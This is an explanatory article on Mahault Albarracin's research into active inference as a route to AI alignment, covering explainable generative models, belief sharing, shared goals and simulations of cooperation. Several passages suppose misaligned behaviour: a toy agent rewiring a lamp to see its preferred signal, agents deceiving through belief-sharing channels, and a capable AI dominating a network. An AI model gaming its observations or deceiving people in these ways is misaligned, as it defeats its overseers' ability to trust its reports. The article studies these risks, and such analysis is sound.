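# Mahault Albarracin on active inference as a framework for AI alignment

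## Albarracin's career and the basics of active inference

Mahault Albarracin is a cognitive scientist who studies how people, and more recently machines, coordinate with one another. Albarracin's main tool is active inference, a way to model or build agents in which perception and action both follow from minimising a quantity called free energy. Albarracin and various co-authors argue that artificial agents built this way could be easier to align, meaning to make their behaviour fit what the people it affects want or value. One reason is that such an agent has an explicit model of its situation and its preferences, which people could in principle inspect. Albarracin co-wrote *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* (2023) on this theme. The other reason is that the agent can also model other people, with a setting for how much their outcomes count. In *Empathy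 Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) call agents that understand and share perspectives essential for alignment in complex social interactions.

### From sexology to cognitive computing

Albarracin seems to have come to computing from sexology. *Mahault Albarracin Ph.D*, a networking profile on Happenstance, lists a bachelor's and a master's degree in sexology, then a doctorate in cognitive computing from the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM). UQAM's doctorate in cognitive informatics takes students from many fields and trains them to model a complex phenomenon in cognitive terms and then find the computing needed to handle it, according to *Professor Julien Mercier now authorized to be academic advisor*, a notice from the university's NeuroLab. Albarracin's papers have carried a UQAM affiliation since at least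 2021.

Albarracin worked in industry at the same time. According to a speakers' agency biography, Champions Speakers' *Mahault Albarracin*, Albarracin joined VERSES, a company that developed AI on active inference principles, in 2021 as head of product innovations and research, and became director of innovations and R&D in 2024. Happenstance lists the title as director of research strategy. The exact titles rest on these promotional pages, but *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025), by Albarracin, de Jager and colleagues, confirms the post by listing Albarracin's affiliations as VERSES and UQAM. The Active Inference Institute (2024), an educational non-profit, also lists Albarracin on that year's Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the organisation but does not manage it.

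Albarracin's affiliation with VERSES AI appears to have ended. In March 2026 the company's interim chief executive told newsletter readers that commercialisation would be the main priority, and on 18 June VERSES AI (2026) announced that it was discontinuing its AI operations. The 14 August 2026 revision of the empathy paper lists Albarracin at UQAM's Laboratoire d'Analyse Cognitive de l'Information and at the Centre of Excellence for AI and Robotics at Sheffield Hallam University, with no mention of VERSES.

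### Social scripts

The link between social norms and free energy is clearest in *A Variational Approach to Scripts* (Albarracin, Constant and colleagues, 2021), co-written with Karl Friston, the neuroscientist behind the free energy principle. In the social sciences, a script is shared knowledge of how a kind of situation goes. The textbook example is the North American restaurant, where customers wait for the host, sit down, order, eat, pay and tip. Researchers call this a strong script because the sequence matters, and someone who gets it wrong, for example by sitting down unasked, meets friction. A weak script covers only what is typical of a situation, with no fixed sequence, such as keeping quiet in a library.

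Psychologists had mostly located scripts in people's heads, while sociologists located them in institutions and shared practices. Albarracin and colleagues wanted one model that covered both, and they treat a script as a learned expectation about how a situation unfolds. A person learns which things go together and what usually comes next, then acts so that the next expected thing happens. The surroundings provide cues, so nobody has to work out the whole situation from scratch. In a bar, for example, dimmed lights and slower music late in the evening show people where they are in the flirting script and make some actions much more likely than others. Active inference is attractive here because it can use the same mathematics to treat a norm as a prediction about other people and as a guide to one's own conduct.

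The paper is conceptual and leaves simulations and behavioural data to future work. Its examples also show that norms can differ from values. A bar that offers women free drinks relies on a script in which men take the lead, and a woman may know that script without liking it. In their later paper on power, Albarracin and colleagues distinguish scripts whose implications people broadly understand from scripts that dominate people who do not benefit from them. An AI system that had learned every local script would be easy to predict, but it would have learned customs, which are a poor guide to what people want.

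### Beliefs and variational free energy

An active inference agent starts from a generative model, a probabilistic model of how hidden states of the world produce what the agent observes. In the scripts paper, this model has four parts, labelled A to D. A gives the probability of each observation in each state, such as the probability of seeing a person with a notepad if that person is the waiter. B describes how states change over time, such as ordering leading to eating. C holds the agent's preferences over outcomes, and D holds its beliefs about the starting state before it observes anything. Albarracin and colleagues place weak scripts in A, C and D, and strong scripts in B and C.

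When an observation arrives, the agent should revise its beliefs. Bayes' rule gives the exact revision, but applying it means adding up over every possible hidden state, which is hopeless in a large model. Statisticians developed a workaround: write down a guess at the answer, then adjust the guess to lower a score. Neuroscientists used the same method in the 2000s to compare models of brain-imaging data, before Friston and others applied it to the behaviour of living things. The score is variational free energy:

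F = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

Here s is the hidden state, o is the observation, and q(s) is the agent's guess, the probability it currently gives to each state. Bayes' rule would give the exact answer, p(s|o), which is the probability of each state given the observation. The probability of the observation itself under the model is p(o). KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q(s) is from p(s|o). It is calculated by multiplying q(s) by the natural logarithm (ln) of q(s)/p(s|o) for each state, then adding up the results. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. The last part, −ln p(o), is called surprise, and it is large when the observation is improbable under the model.

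The agent can compute F even though the formula contains the answer it cannot compute, because the formula can be rearranged into quantities the agent has. F also equals KL[q(s) || p(s)] minus the average of ln p(o|s) under q. The first term, complexity, is how far the belief has moved from the prior p(s), the belief held before the observation. The second, accuracy, is how well the belief accounts for what the agent saw. A good script keeps F low by supplying a prior that needs little revision.

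For example, a machine might be equally likely to be healthy or faulty, with a green lamp that glows with probability 0.8 if the machine is healthy and 0.2 if it is faulty. The overall probability that the lamp glows is 0.5, so the surprise when it does is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Bayes' rule then puts the probability of "healthy" at 0.8. If the agent keeps its belief at 0.5, the mismatch adds about 0.22 to the surprise, and F is about 0.92. If it moves its belief to 0.8, the mismatch disappears and F falls to about 0.69. Moving too far, to 0.95, raises F to about 0.79. No belief can bring F below about 0.69, because the surprise depends only on the model and the observation. To reduce surprise in future, the agent has to improve its model or act to change what it observes.

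Precision is the weight that a belief or signal gets, and a more precise observation moves a belief further. A lamp that glowed 99% of the time on healthy machines and 1% of the time on faulty ones would be a more precise signal, and the same glow would raise the belief that the machine is healthy to 0.99.

### Expected free energy and choice

Variational free energy scores beliefs about observations that the agent already has. A plan concerns observations that have yet to arrive, so the agent needs a different score, called expected free energy. A common form is:

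G(π) = −E[ln p(o|C)] − E[KL[q(s|o,π) || q(s|π)]]

Here π is a plan, and E is an average over the observations the agent expects if it follows that plan. The preference prior, p(o|C), is a probability distribution that gives higher probability to outcomes the agent wants more, so the first term is low when a plan is expected to lead to preferred outcomes. The second term measures how much the agent expects a new observation to change its beliefs about the state, from q(s|π) to q(s|o,π). Because of the minus sign, plans from which the agent expects to learn more get a lower score. The Active Inference Institute compares the process to Twenty Questions, in which each answer shapes the next question.

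In the machine example, before anyone has looked at the lamp, the agent can either read the lamp, which yields about 0.19 units of information on average, or rewire it so that it always glows, which yields none. The table gives G for both plans under two preference priors.

| Preference prior | Read the lamp | Rewire the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: glowing 0.5, dark 0.5 | 0.69 − 0.19 = 0.50 | 0.69 − 0 = 0.69 |
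| Strong: glowing 0.9, dark 0.1 | 1.20 − 0.19 = 1.01 | 0.11 − 0 = 0.11 |

Lower is better, so the indifferent agent reads the lamp. The agent that strongly prefers to see green rewires it, and then can't tell whether the machine works. This happens because the preference is attached to the observation, as is usual. The scripts paper also defines a goal as a set of preferred sensory consequences. A designer could instead attach the preference to the hidden state, so that the agent prefers a healthy machine and gains nothing by rewiring the lamp, but someone would still have to choose the right target.

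Agents in these models choose plans at random, with lower-scoring plans more likely to be chosen. The probability of each plan is proportional to exp(−βG), where β is the precision of action selection. The indifferent agent above reads the lamp about 55% of the time at β = 1 and about 87% of the time at β = 10.

### Preferences and rewards

The usual alternative to this scheme is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect reward, a number the designer assigns to each outcome. If the list of outcomes is finite, the designer can turn a reward function into a preference prior by making each outcome's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. The first term of G then ranks plans exactly as expected reward would.

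Active inference adds the second term. A pure reward maximiser explores only as far as exploring increases its reward, and engineers often add a bonus for novelty to make it explore more. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) presents it as a main advantage that active inference needs no such ad hoc bonus, because one formula covers both preferences and information-seeking. The scale of the preferences therefore matters. Doubling every reward doesn't change a pure reward maximiser's choices, but in active inference it sharpens the preference prior, so preferences can outweigh curiosity, as in the second row of the table. Combining the two terms changes how the agent behaves, but it doesn't ensure that the agent's preferences are good.

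### The free energy principle

Judging Albarracin's argument requires separating active inference from the free energy principle, though people often use the terms interchangeably. The free energy principle is the claim that a system which persists can be described as minimising free energy. It starts from homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps its blood sugar, for instance, within a narrow range. *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law of Algorithmic Learning* describes Friston's theory as saying that an organism resists decay by keeping its long-term average surprise low. The Active Inference Institute extends the idea to all systems "from elementary particles to planetary ecosystems".

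If every lasting system fits the principle's description, a harmful AI system that lasts fits it too, so the principle cannot help anyone choose between designs. The mathematics does not help with that choice either. Variational free energy in itself only measures how dissimilar two mathematical objects are, as *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* points out, and the biology has to come from somewhere else.

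Active inference as an engineering method is narrower. A designer writes a generative model, sets a preference prior, and has the agent update its beliefs by lowering F and choose plans by G. The designer can then compare this agent with one built another way. Evidence that brains minimise free energy would not make software built with this method any safer. Nor is a simulated agent that cooperates evidence about brains or about persisting systems in general.

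*The two conceptions of Active Inference*, an essay on the same confusion, distinguishes an architecture for agents from a theory of what an ideal agent is. It warns that active inference will win if architectures are scored against the theory, because the architecture and the theory share the same mathematics. The essay recommends comparing architectures on the properties that engineers want for a concrete task. One such property is the source of the preferences, which the theory in its most general form leaves unspecified. This is a large omission for alignment, since an agent can update its beliefs flawlessly and plan well while its preference prior holds something that nobody affected by it would want.

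## The theoretical case for aligned agents

In three papers from 2022 to 2024, Albarracin and her co-authors make most of the theoretical case that active inference agents could be easier to align. They claim that people could see what such an agent believes and why it acts, that agents could pool knowledge with people and one another, and that a group could come to share goals. The papers are proposals and report no new experiments.

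### Readable beliefs

*Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* criticizes deep neural networks as black boxes. Users can see the inputs and outputs, but the learned parameters between them explain little. Albarracin and six co-authors propose using an explicit generative model instead, with every factor labelled. An auditor could then check, for example, how much the belief that a patient has an infection contributed to the system's advice, and how sure the system was. At one level, they write, committing to a generative model "dissolves the explainability problem".

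They also want the agent to explain itself, so they propose a three-level architecture borrowed from a 2021 model of human attention by Lars Sandved-Smith and colleagues. The bottom level is an ordinary active inference agent. The middle level takes the bottom level's conclusions as its data. Its actions are mental, such as shifting attention, which changes the precision that the bottom level assigns to different signals. The top level uses the middle level's conclusions to infer where the system's attention currently is. Messages also run downwards, so the upper levels can redirect the lower ones.

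Suppose a diagnostic system built this way concludes that a patient has flu. The bottom level holds that belief, the middle level records that it rests mostly on a temperature reading, and the top level detects that the system has been attending to temperature and neglecting a rash. The system could then look again or tell the doctor. The terms for this are confusing because philosophers of mind call a mental process "transparent" when a person doesn't notice it and "opaque" when the person can examine it. In this sense, an AI system explains itself by making its own reasoning opaque.

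The last component is an interface that turns all this into ordinary language, and the authors suggest a large language model for the job.

They did not build or test the system, but they cite earlier models as evidence that parts of it could work. In 2019, Ryan Smith and colleagues gave a similar layered agent the ability to report its emotional states. Parr and Pezzulo (2021), in *Understanding, Explanation, and Active Inference*, described an agent with a higher-level model that tries to predict which plans the agent itself will choose. An explanation from such an agent is a hypothesis about its own behaviour, and it can be wrong. The language model is another source of error, since the authors themselves class language models as black boxes, and a fluent account might not match the agent's beliefs. An obvious test would be to change a belief in the generative model and check whether the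 spoken explanation changes with it.

Larger models are also harder to interpret. A designer who writes a model of a restaurant with a dozen hidden states can name each one, but a system that learns thousands of states from data has no labels for them, so someone has to work out what each state stands for, much as researchers do with neural networks. Even a perfect report of a harmful preference helps only if somebody reads it and can stop the agent.

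### Shared models

Explicit beliefs would also be easier to pass from one agent to another. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead et al., 2022) proposes networks of people and machines that exchange such beliefs. Albarracin is the sixth of 20 authors, all affiliated with VERSES, so the white paper is better read as the company's research programme than as Albarracin's own view.

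The main example is an elephant in a dark room. One person feeling around would find a tail, then some legs, then a trunk, and eventually work out what was there. Six people spread around the room could reach the same conclusion much faster by telling each other what they feel, provided they all know what a trunk is and have a word for it. These concepts are the part of the generative model that everyone needs to share.

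Formally, the authors describe such a group as a factor graph, a network whose nodes are the pieces of a generative model and whose links carry messages between them. Each agent is a cluster of nodes. Messages within a cluster are the agent's reasoning, and messages between clusters are communication. Every message contains the numbers that describe a probability distribution, so the receiver learns both the sender's best guess and how uncertain the sender is. Agents attend to the messages they expect to learn the most from.

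The green lamp in the earlier example raised the odds that the machine was healthy from even to four to one, a probability of 0.8. If a second agent has seen an independent lamp of the same quality, the odds multiply by four again, to sixteen to one, and the probability rises to about 0.94. But if the second agent has only heard about the first lamp, the pair will count the same evidence twice and reach 0.94 when only 0.8 is justified. Friston and colleagues want every message to include its origin, which could help agents catch such repeats.

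*Federated inference and belief sharing* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the exchange with three simulated agents, imagined as birds watching for a predator. Each bird sees about a third of the horizon and hears the other two. It announces where it thinks the intruder is, and whether the intruder is near or far and friendly or not. The simulation assumes honesty by making each call match the bird's beliefs. A bird that wanted to harm its neighbours could use the same channel to report falsely that there was no predator.

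The white paper ends with a plan in stages, each with a timeframe and a rating of how far software demonstrations had come.

| Stage | What defines it | Demonstration in software | Timeframe |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0, systemic | Turns inputs into outputs so as to optimise a set value or cost | Existing AI | None |
| S1, sentient | Updates beliefs and plans both to learn and to satisfy preferences | Established | 6 months |
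| S2, sophisticated | Plans by asking what it will believe after acting | Established | 1 year |
| S3, sympathetic | Models the dispositions of users, other AI systems and itself | Provisional | 2 years |
| S4, shared | A collective formed by S3 agents, people and other AI systems | Aspirational | 8 years |

The authors use "sentient" to mean responsive to sensory input, and explicitly not to mean conscious. They equate S2 with what most people call artificial general intelligence and S4, roughly, with superintelligence. The first three timeframes have passed, even counting from the paper's January 2024 revision. The last had not yet ended when VERSES left AI in June 2026.

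"Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles" places alignment at stage S3, "sympathetic" intelligence, which is the ability to share parts of one's generative model, take another's perspective and understand the world similarly enough to coordinate. Albarracin and her co-authors warn that a network could lose its diversity of perspectives, or settle into a relationship like that of predator and prey. They are still optimistic, because nature has many examples of intelligent parts working together, above all in the human body. But bodies also get tumours, and a predator hunts better when it can predict its prey, so perspective-taking can't be enough for alignment.

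The collective at S4 might also have preferences that none of its members has, so without a way to model the collective itself, a network of readable agents could still be unreadable as a whole. *As One and Many* (2025) offers a method for reconstructing the generative model of an agent that emerges from a group and comparing it with the members' models. The paper reports no known earlier work that did either.

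### Shared goals

To explain how a group comes to share a goal, *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference* (Albarracin, Pitliya and colleagues, 2024) draws on Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, which is the descriptive study of conscious experience. Husserl argued that our experience of the present includes what has just happened and what we expect to happen next. Someone listening to a melody hears the current note while still holding on to the notes just gone, which Husserl called retention, and anticipating the next one, which he called protention. Both are automatic, unlike remembering last week's concert or planning to go to another. A note that fits the anticipation brings what Husserl called fulfilment, while a wrong note brings frustration and changes what the listener expects the next time.

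Albarracin, Pitliya and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping Husserlian phenomenology onto active inference*, had already matched these ideas to the parts of a generative model. Raw sensory input corresponds to the observation, and the thing perceived to the hidden state. Background knowledge, which Husserl described as the sediment of past experience, corresponds to parameters such as A, which links states to observations, and B, which links each state to the next. Albarracin and colleagues suggest that protention is either the prediction that the agent compares with incoming data or the working of B, which estimates what comes next from what has just occurred and so covers retention too. Free energy then measures frustration. They call the mapping a first sketch and leave the choice between the two accounts of protention to later work.

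The 2024 paper adds the idea of a shared protention, in which agents anticipate the same next movement and act on it. For example, two people carrying a table through a doorway both feel that it has just started to swing left, expect it to keep swinging, and shift their grip in advance. Albarracin and colleagues also say that each agent's expectations should include the other's. The carrier in front might slow down before a step, knowing that the one behind can't see it and expects level ground.

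The paper uses category theory, the mathematics of how parts compose into wholes, to write this down. Suppose the front carrier can either look at the doorway and see whether it is clear or blocked, or look away and see nothing useful. The polynomial y² + y represents this interaction with the world. It has one term for each action, and each term's exponent is the number of possible observations during that action. This lets the possible observations depend on the action, whereas standard active inference models use one fixed list. To describe a group, the paper combines the members' polynomials and gives each agent a model that predicts what all the members will do and observe.

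As the authors point out, nothing so far makes those predictions compatible. For that they use a sheaf, which attaches information to overlapping regions so that pieces that agree on the overlaps join into exactly one whole. The front carrier knows about the doorway and the table, and the rear carrier knows about the table and the hall behind. If both expect the table to turn left, their partial accounts join into one that covers all three. If the rear carrier instead expects it to turn right, no single account can contain both expectations, and the disagreement can be traced mathematically to the table. The carriers would have to communicate until they agreed. The authors point to existing methods for reaching consensus or getting as close to it as possible.

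Even if every pair of agents agrees, their beliefs may be inconsistent as a whole. Suppose three observers each watch two of three lamps. The first believes that lamps 1 and 2 always match, the second that lamps 2 and 3 always match, and the third that lamps 1 and 3 never match. All three think each lamp they watch is equally likely to be on or off, so any two of them agree about the lamp they both watch. But no single account can satisfy all three, because the first two beliefs imply that lamps 1 and 3 always match.

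Albarracin and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal "does not provide a specific testable model yet". Co-author Toby St Clere Smithe took the mathematics further the same year in *Structured Active Inference* (2024). The paper gives every agent's generative model an explicit interface and lists formal methods and safe AI among its keywords.

A harder problem is that people can share an anticipation without sharing a goal. A guard and a prisoner may both expect the cell door to close at nine and act on it, the guard by reaching for the key and the prisoner by stepping back. This difference is easy to miss in active inference because preferences and predictions are both expressed as probabilities of outcomes. Two agents can make the same predictions about how the world will change and still have different preference priors.

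Albarracin's other co-authored papers examine how coordination can harm some members of a group. Albarracin, Bouchard-Joly and colleagues (2024), in *Feeling our place in the world*, treat self-esteem as a gauge of social standing that people infer partly from how others react to them. Groups include or reject members according to shared ideals, and people who are rejected can lose access to resources, so a consensus may harm those who fit it badly. *Sustainability under Active Inference* (2024), which Albarracin co-wrote, argues that resilience is not enough, because a system can absorb shocks while preserving the arrangements that make it vulnerable. A sustainable system has to keep meeting needs over time without using up what it depends on, including care work and community ties. In the paper on social power, Albarracin and colleagues trace power from physical action up to complex social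 dynamics. According to the announcement of de Jager's *Active ignorance*, a public conversation with Albarracin, that paper ties gaining and keeping power to cognitive processing capacity as well as to social interaction. If so, a very capable AI system could dominate a network even if every member could speak freely.

### Conflicting preferences

Agents with the same beliefs can still want incompatible things. For example, two robots might both need the only charger in a building and agree on where it is and how fast each of them moves. Each robot's preference prior gives probability 0.9 to getting the charger itself and 0.1 to the other robot getting it. If the first robot gets it, the preference term of expected free energy is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, for that robot and −ln 0.1, or about 2.30, for the other. If the second robot gets it, the numbers swap. This is a zero-sum game because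 one robot's gain is the other's loss, so exchanging beliefs about the quickest route would help them compete for the charger but wouldn't resolve the conflict.

Friston and colleagues offer a partial answer in the white paper: shared goals emerge from shared generative models. Preferences are part of the generative model, so agents that shared all of it would share their preferences too. The two robots already have identical preferences in one sense, since both models contain "I get the charger", but "I" means a different robot in each. The white paper defines preferences in this first-person way, as how likely it is that "this would happen to me". To avoid the conflict, the robots would need a common view about who should get what. Friston and colleagues also want to protect individuality and diverse perspectives, so they can't solve the problem by giving everyone the same preferences.

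The shared protentions paper suggests another reply, which is to treat the conflict as a disagreement and reduce it. That would work well if the two carriers disagreed about the angle of the table. But if one wants the table in the kitchen and the other wants it in the garden, the closest compromise might leave it in the doorway, where neither wants it. One of them has to give way, and a method for joining compatible beliefs has no rule for deciding which one, or what that carrier should get in return.

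Albarracin's strongest reply came later, in the 2026 empathy paper with Pae and colleagues, which gives each agent a stake in its partner's outcomes. If the robots weighted both scores equally, either result would be worth about 1.20 to both, and neither would have a reason to race. This removes the conflict, but only by adding concern for others separately. In the paper's simulations, predicting a partner did not by itself produce cooperation.

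### Where preferences come from

A designer who makes an agent care about others still has to say what is good for them. The paper on Husserl lists preferences among the parameters that an experimenter either specifies in advance or learns from data. Specifying them in advance amounts to writing a reward function. The LessWrong page on the *free energy principle* notes that active inference is formally equivalent to one formulation of reinforcement learning, control as inference. Friston and colleagues instead treat Bayesian reinforcement learning as a special case of active inference, in which the agent has one very precise preference, for reward, and hardly cares about anything else.

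They see an advantage in giving an agent many preferences of different strengths. A person strongly prefers not to be eaten, and mildly prefers coffee to tea in the morning. An agent with many such preferences may be less likely to sacrifice everything else to maximize a single number. This seems a sensible design, but engineers can give a reinforcement learner several objectives too, and the designer can get each added preference wrong.

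Learning preferences from people looks more promising. Friston and colleagues expect a truly intelligent system to become curious about its users and ask them questions, and expected free energy rewards an agent for resolving its uncertainty about what people want. But an agent could use what it learns to deceive people, so it also needs some reason to act for their benefit. People's choices may also reflect habit or social pressure more than their values.

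Lancelot Da Costa, Friston and colleagues supply that link in a 2024 roadmap for aligned agents. They sketch agents that infer how well others are doing and act cautiously to avoid making them worse off. This is the best reply to the objection, because the designer specifies only a general concern for others and the agent learns the details from the people themselves. The designer must still define well-being and decide how to weigh one person's against another's.

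Active inference offers one definition of well-being, and a machine's behavior would depend heavily on which definition it used. *Sustainability under Active Inference* associates high free energy with stress and low well-being, and good well-being with a model that predicts the world accurately. A machine that took this literally could raise people's well-being by making their lives more predictable, for example by keeping unexpected visitors away. The paper also counts pursuing goals that fit one's own values as part of well-being. That would rule out a dull, predictable life for most people, but the machine would still have to know what their values are.

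Friston and colleagues write in their white paper that AI systems trained on data from an unequal society will reproduce its biases whatever technology they use, and that such concerns "cannot be resolved through narrowly technical means". They expect that some combination of social policy, government regulation and ethical norms will also be necessary.

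## What the simulations found

Albarracin has co-written three simulation studies that implement parts of this argument in software. The 2022 and 2024 studies examined how groups of active inference agents form beliefs, and found that agents can make one another more certain without outside evidence. The 2026 study, on empathy, is the most relevant to alignment because it examines when an agent that can predict its partner will also treat that partner well.

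### Curiosity and echo chambers

In *Epistemic Communities under Active Inference* (2022), Albarracin, Demekas and colleagues simulated a small social network loosely based on Twitter. Each agent weighs two rival ideas. At every step it posts a hashtag, usually for the idea it finds more likely, and chooses one neighbour's hashtag to read. It can't see what its neighbours believe, so it infers this from their posts, assuming that a post matches the poster's belief about 73% of the time. Neither idea is true or false in the simulation, so the agents' only evidence comes from one another.

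Expected free energy rewards an agent for learning, but the agent uses its own model to estimate how much it will learn, and that model can be wrong. The researchers gave every agent the belief that posts are more informative when they come from someone who is right. Since each agent also believes its own view is probably right, it expects to learn more from neighbours who share that view than from those who disagree.

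The study varied the strength of this bias, how changeable the agents thought their neighbours' opinions were, how quickly reading a particular neighbour became a habit, and how densely the network was connected. Each combination ran 100 times with 15 agents. Echo chambers formed, and habits made them worse. In a simpler test, one agent chose between two neighbours who always contradicted each other. With a strong enough bias, it became nearly certain of one idea, most likely the one held by the neighbour it read first. The same happened when it assumed its neighbours' opinions were fixed, which gave it little reason to check on them again.

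The researchers built in the bias, so the study doesn't show that active inference agents generally end up in echo chambers. But it shows that curiosity doesn't protect agents from them, which weakens the hope that a curious AI system would learn what its users want. Such a system might keep consulting the users whose preferences it already predicts with confidence.

### When shared beliefs mislead

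*Belief sharing* (Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2024), which Albarracin co-wrote, tested the proposal that agents should pool their beliefs. The agents move between connected locations, looking for an object. Looking at a location gives the right answer 80% of the time, and the agents can tell each other where they think the object is.

In one run, two agents started out leaning slightly toward one of two possible locations for the object and could not gather any new evidence. Their confidence grew anyway, because each agent treated the other's belief as new evidence. If both agents start with odds of two to one, three exchanges raise each agent's odds to four to one, then sixteen to one, then 256 to one.

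In another run, four agents started with a strong, mistaken belief in a single location. All four eventually went there but still couldn't rule it out, because the others' messages outweighed what they saw themselves. The paper calls this self-doubt.

The remedy was to have each agent send only what its latest observation implied about the object's location, without its earlier beliefs. The receiver then updates as though it had made that observation itself. Both problems disappeared when the simulations were run this way from the same starting points.

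Çatal and colleagues also compared the methods across every combination of starting positions and object locations. Agents that exchanged full beliefs found the object about as often as agents that exchanged only observations, and both did better than agents that didn't communicate. The errors from sharing beliefs appeared when the agents began with the same unfounded belief, which could be common among AI systems trained on the same data.

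The remedy also assumes that the agents are honest and interpret observations in the same way. *Contagious Misinterpretations* (2026), a theoretical paper, considers communities that each need to interpret their evidence differently. If they adopt one another's rules for interpreting evidence, they can all end up believing something false, even when exchanging beliefs alone would have led them to the truth.

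### A game of cooperation

An agent can have accurate beliefs about people and still act against their interests. Albarracin and colleagues studied this in their empathy paper using the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, over many rounds. The table gives the agent's points first and its partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
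|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns the agent more in the current round, whatever the partner does. But if both players defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated.

Demekas, Heins and Klein (2023), in *An analytical model of active inference in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, had already built active inference agents that play this game. Those agents kept track of the four possible outcomes but had no separate model of the other player. The 2026 agents have one, so they have a theory of mind, meaning a model of what another agent believes, wants or will do. They also have an empathy parameter, λ, which sets how much the partner's outcomes count:

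G_social = (1 − λ)G_self + λG_other

G_self and G_other are the expected free energies of the agent and its partner. In this game they reduce to each player's expected points with the sign reversed. At λ = 0 the agent weighs only G_self, at λ = 1 only G_other, and at λ = 0.5 both equally. Another term rewards moves likely to reveal what kind of partner the agent is facing.

Leaving that term aside, the choice is simple enough to work out by hand. Let p be the chance, as the agent sees it, that the partner will cooperate. By cooperating, the agent gives up 2 points if the partner cooperates and 1 if the partner defects, or 1 + p on average. The partner gains 3 points in the first case and 4 in the second, or 4 − p on average. Weighting the loss by 1 − λ and the gain by λ gives cooperation an advantage of

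λ(4 − p) − (1 − λ)(1 + p) = 5λ − p − 1

With p = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, the advantage is −0.5. The agents choose with some randomness, set by their precision. At a precision of 4, this agent cooperates about 12% of the time. Raising λ to 0.5 raises the advantage to 1 and the chance of cooperating to about 98%. The next table gives the chance of cooperating for other values.

| λ | Expects defection (p = 0) | Unsure (p = 0.5) | Expects cooperation (p = 1) |
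|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 12% | 1.8% |
| 0.3 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| 0.4 | 98% | 88% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 98% | 88% |
| 0.6 | 99.97% | 99.8% | 98% |

Oddly, an agent with some concern for its partner is more likely to cooperate if it expects the partner to defect, because cooperating then lowers its own score by only 1 point and raises the partner's by 4. So "cooperation" in this model includes knowingly letting a partner take advantage.

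### Learning about the partner

The agents can also infer what their partner is like, which the paper calls opponent inversion. An agent keeps a large set of candidate profiles of its partner. Each profile has a general tendency to cooperate, a tendency to return what it receives, a precision and its own λ. After every round, the agent gives more weight to the profiles that predicted the partner's move. If two profiles start out equally likely, and one cooperates 90% of the time and the other 20%, two cooperative moves raise the probability of the first to about 0.95. Until the agent has learned enough, it relies partly on a simpler default prediction.

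When opponent inference was on and both agents had the same λ, both cooperated in 19.5% of rounds at λ = 0.30, 53.0% at 0.40 and 82.9% at 0.50. These figures look low compared with those in the table because they count only rounds in which both agents cooperated. Two agents that each cooperated independently in 73% of rounds would both cooperate in only about 53% of them.

When Albarracin and colleagues kept opponent inference but set λ to zero, there was effectively no mutual cooperation. This is the paper's central comparison, and it supports their view that understanding others and caring about them are separate abilities. But the result nearly follows from the setup, because an agent that plans one round at a time and has no concern for its partner (the top row of the table) almost never cooperates, however good its predictions are.

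It is less clear whether opponent inference helps agents that do have some concern. The August 2026 revision reports that opponent inference modestly increases cooperation with a cooperative partner, while the February version reported a slight decrease, from 45.0% to 43.2% at λ = 0.2. The effect should depend on the default prediction that learning replaces. An agent that expected defection would cooperate less after learning that its partner was cooperative, while an agent that was certain of cooperation would cooperate more if learning made it less certain.

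The revision seems inconsistent about that default. For an agent with λ = 0.2 facing a partner at 0.7, with opponent inference off, one section gives a cooperation rate of 49.1% and another gives 1.8%. In the table, the first figure fits an agent that expects defection and the second fits one that expects cooperation, so the two sections may have used different defaults. Until the authors clarify which default they used, neither figure is a sound baseline for judging the effect of learning.

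### The exploited agent

Unequal concern leads to exploitation. An agent with λ = 0.6 played 100 rounds against a partner that always defected, in a test repeated with 10 random seeds. The agent predicted the defections almost perfectly (its Brier score, the average squared error of its forecasts, was 0.001), but it kept cooperating and earned 0 points per round while its partner earned 5.

Better prediction would not have stopped the agent from cooperating with a defector. Even when it is sure that its partner will defect, it weights its own loss of 1 point from cooperating at 0.4 and its partner's gain of 4 points at 0.6, which favours cooperating by 2. This agent cooperated in 97–100% of rounds against every fixed strategy in the test. The February version compared the quick return to cooperation after a stray defection to apology and forgiveness, but an agent with a high λ would have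 cooperated in the next round anyway.

Self-sacrifice can harm people even when the machine has no welfare of its own. An AI assistant negotiating a contract would be giving away its client's money, and anyone who knew how it worked could take advantage. The authors suggest letting λ fall when a partner turns out to be selfish. They had not implemented this, and the agent might then withdraw its concern from someone it had misjudged.

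### Planning ahead

The February version also reported that agents cooperated less when they planned further ahead, and presented this as support for the worry that more capable systems can be harder to align. The August revision replaced that conclusion after tests against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's previous move. In these tests, deeper planning raised an agent's cooperation from 0.470 to 0.947 at λ = 0.3.

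The reason is that a tit-for-tat partner rewards cooperation one round later. At λ = 0.3, the partner's cooperation in the next round is worth an extra 1.5 points to the agent if the agent also cooperates in that round, and 2.5 if it defects. By the same measure, the agent loses at most half a point by cooperating now. An agent that looks only at the current round misses this benefit.

Two simulated agents respond to each other less strongly than tit-for-tat does, and deeper planning slightly reduced cooperation between them. The fall was larger in a separate test with opponent inference off, where mutual cooperation at λ = 0.3 dropped from 0.78 when the agents looked one round ahead to 0.56 when they looked four ahead. This may be partly because the planner averages a plan's score over all its rounds, so the first move counts for less in a longer plan and the choice becomes more random.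 Two agents choosing entirely at random would both cooperate in 0.25 of rounds. The results moved towards that figure under all three sets of payoffs in the test, which in one case meant a slight increase in cooperation.

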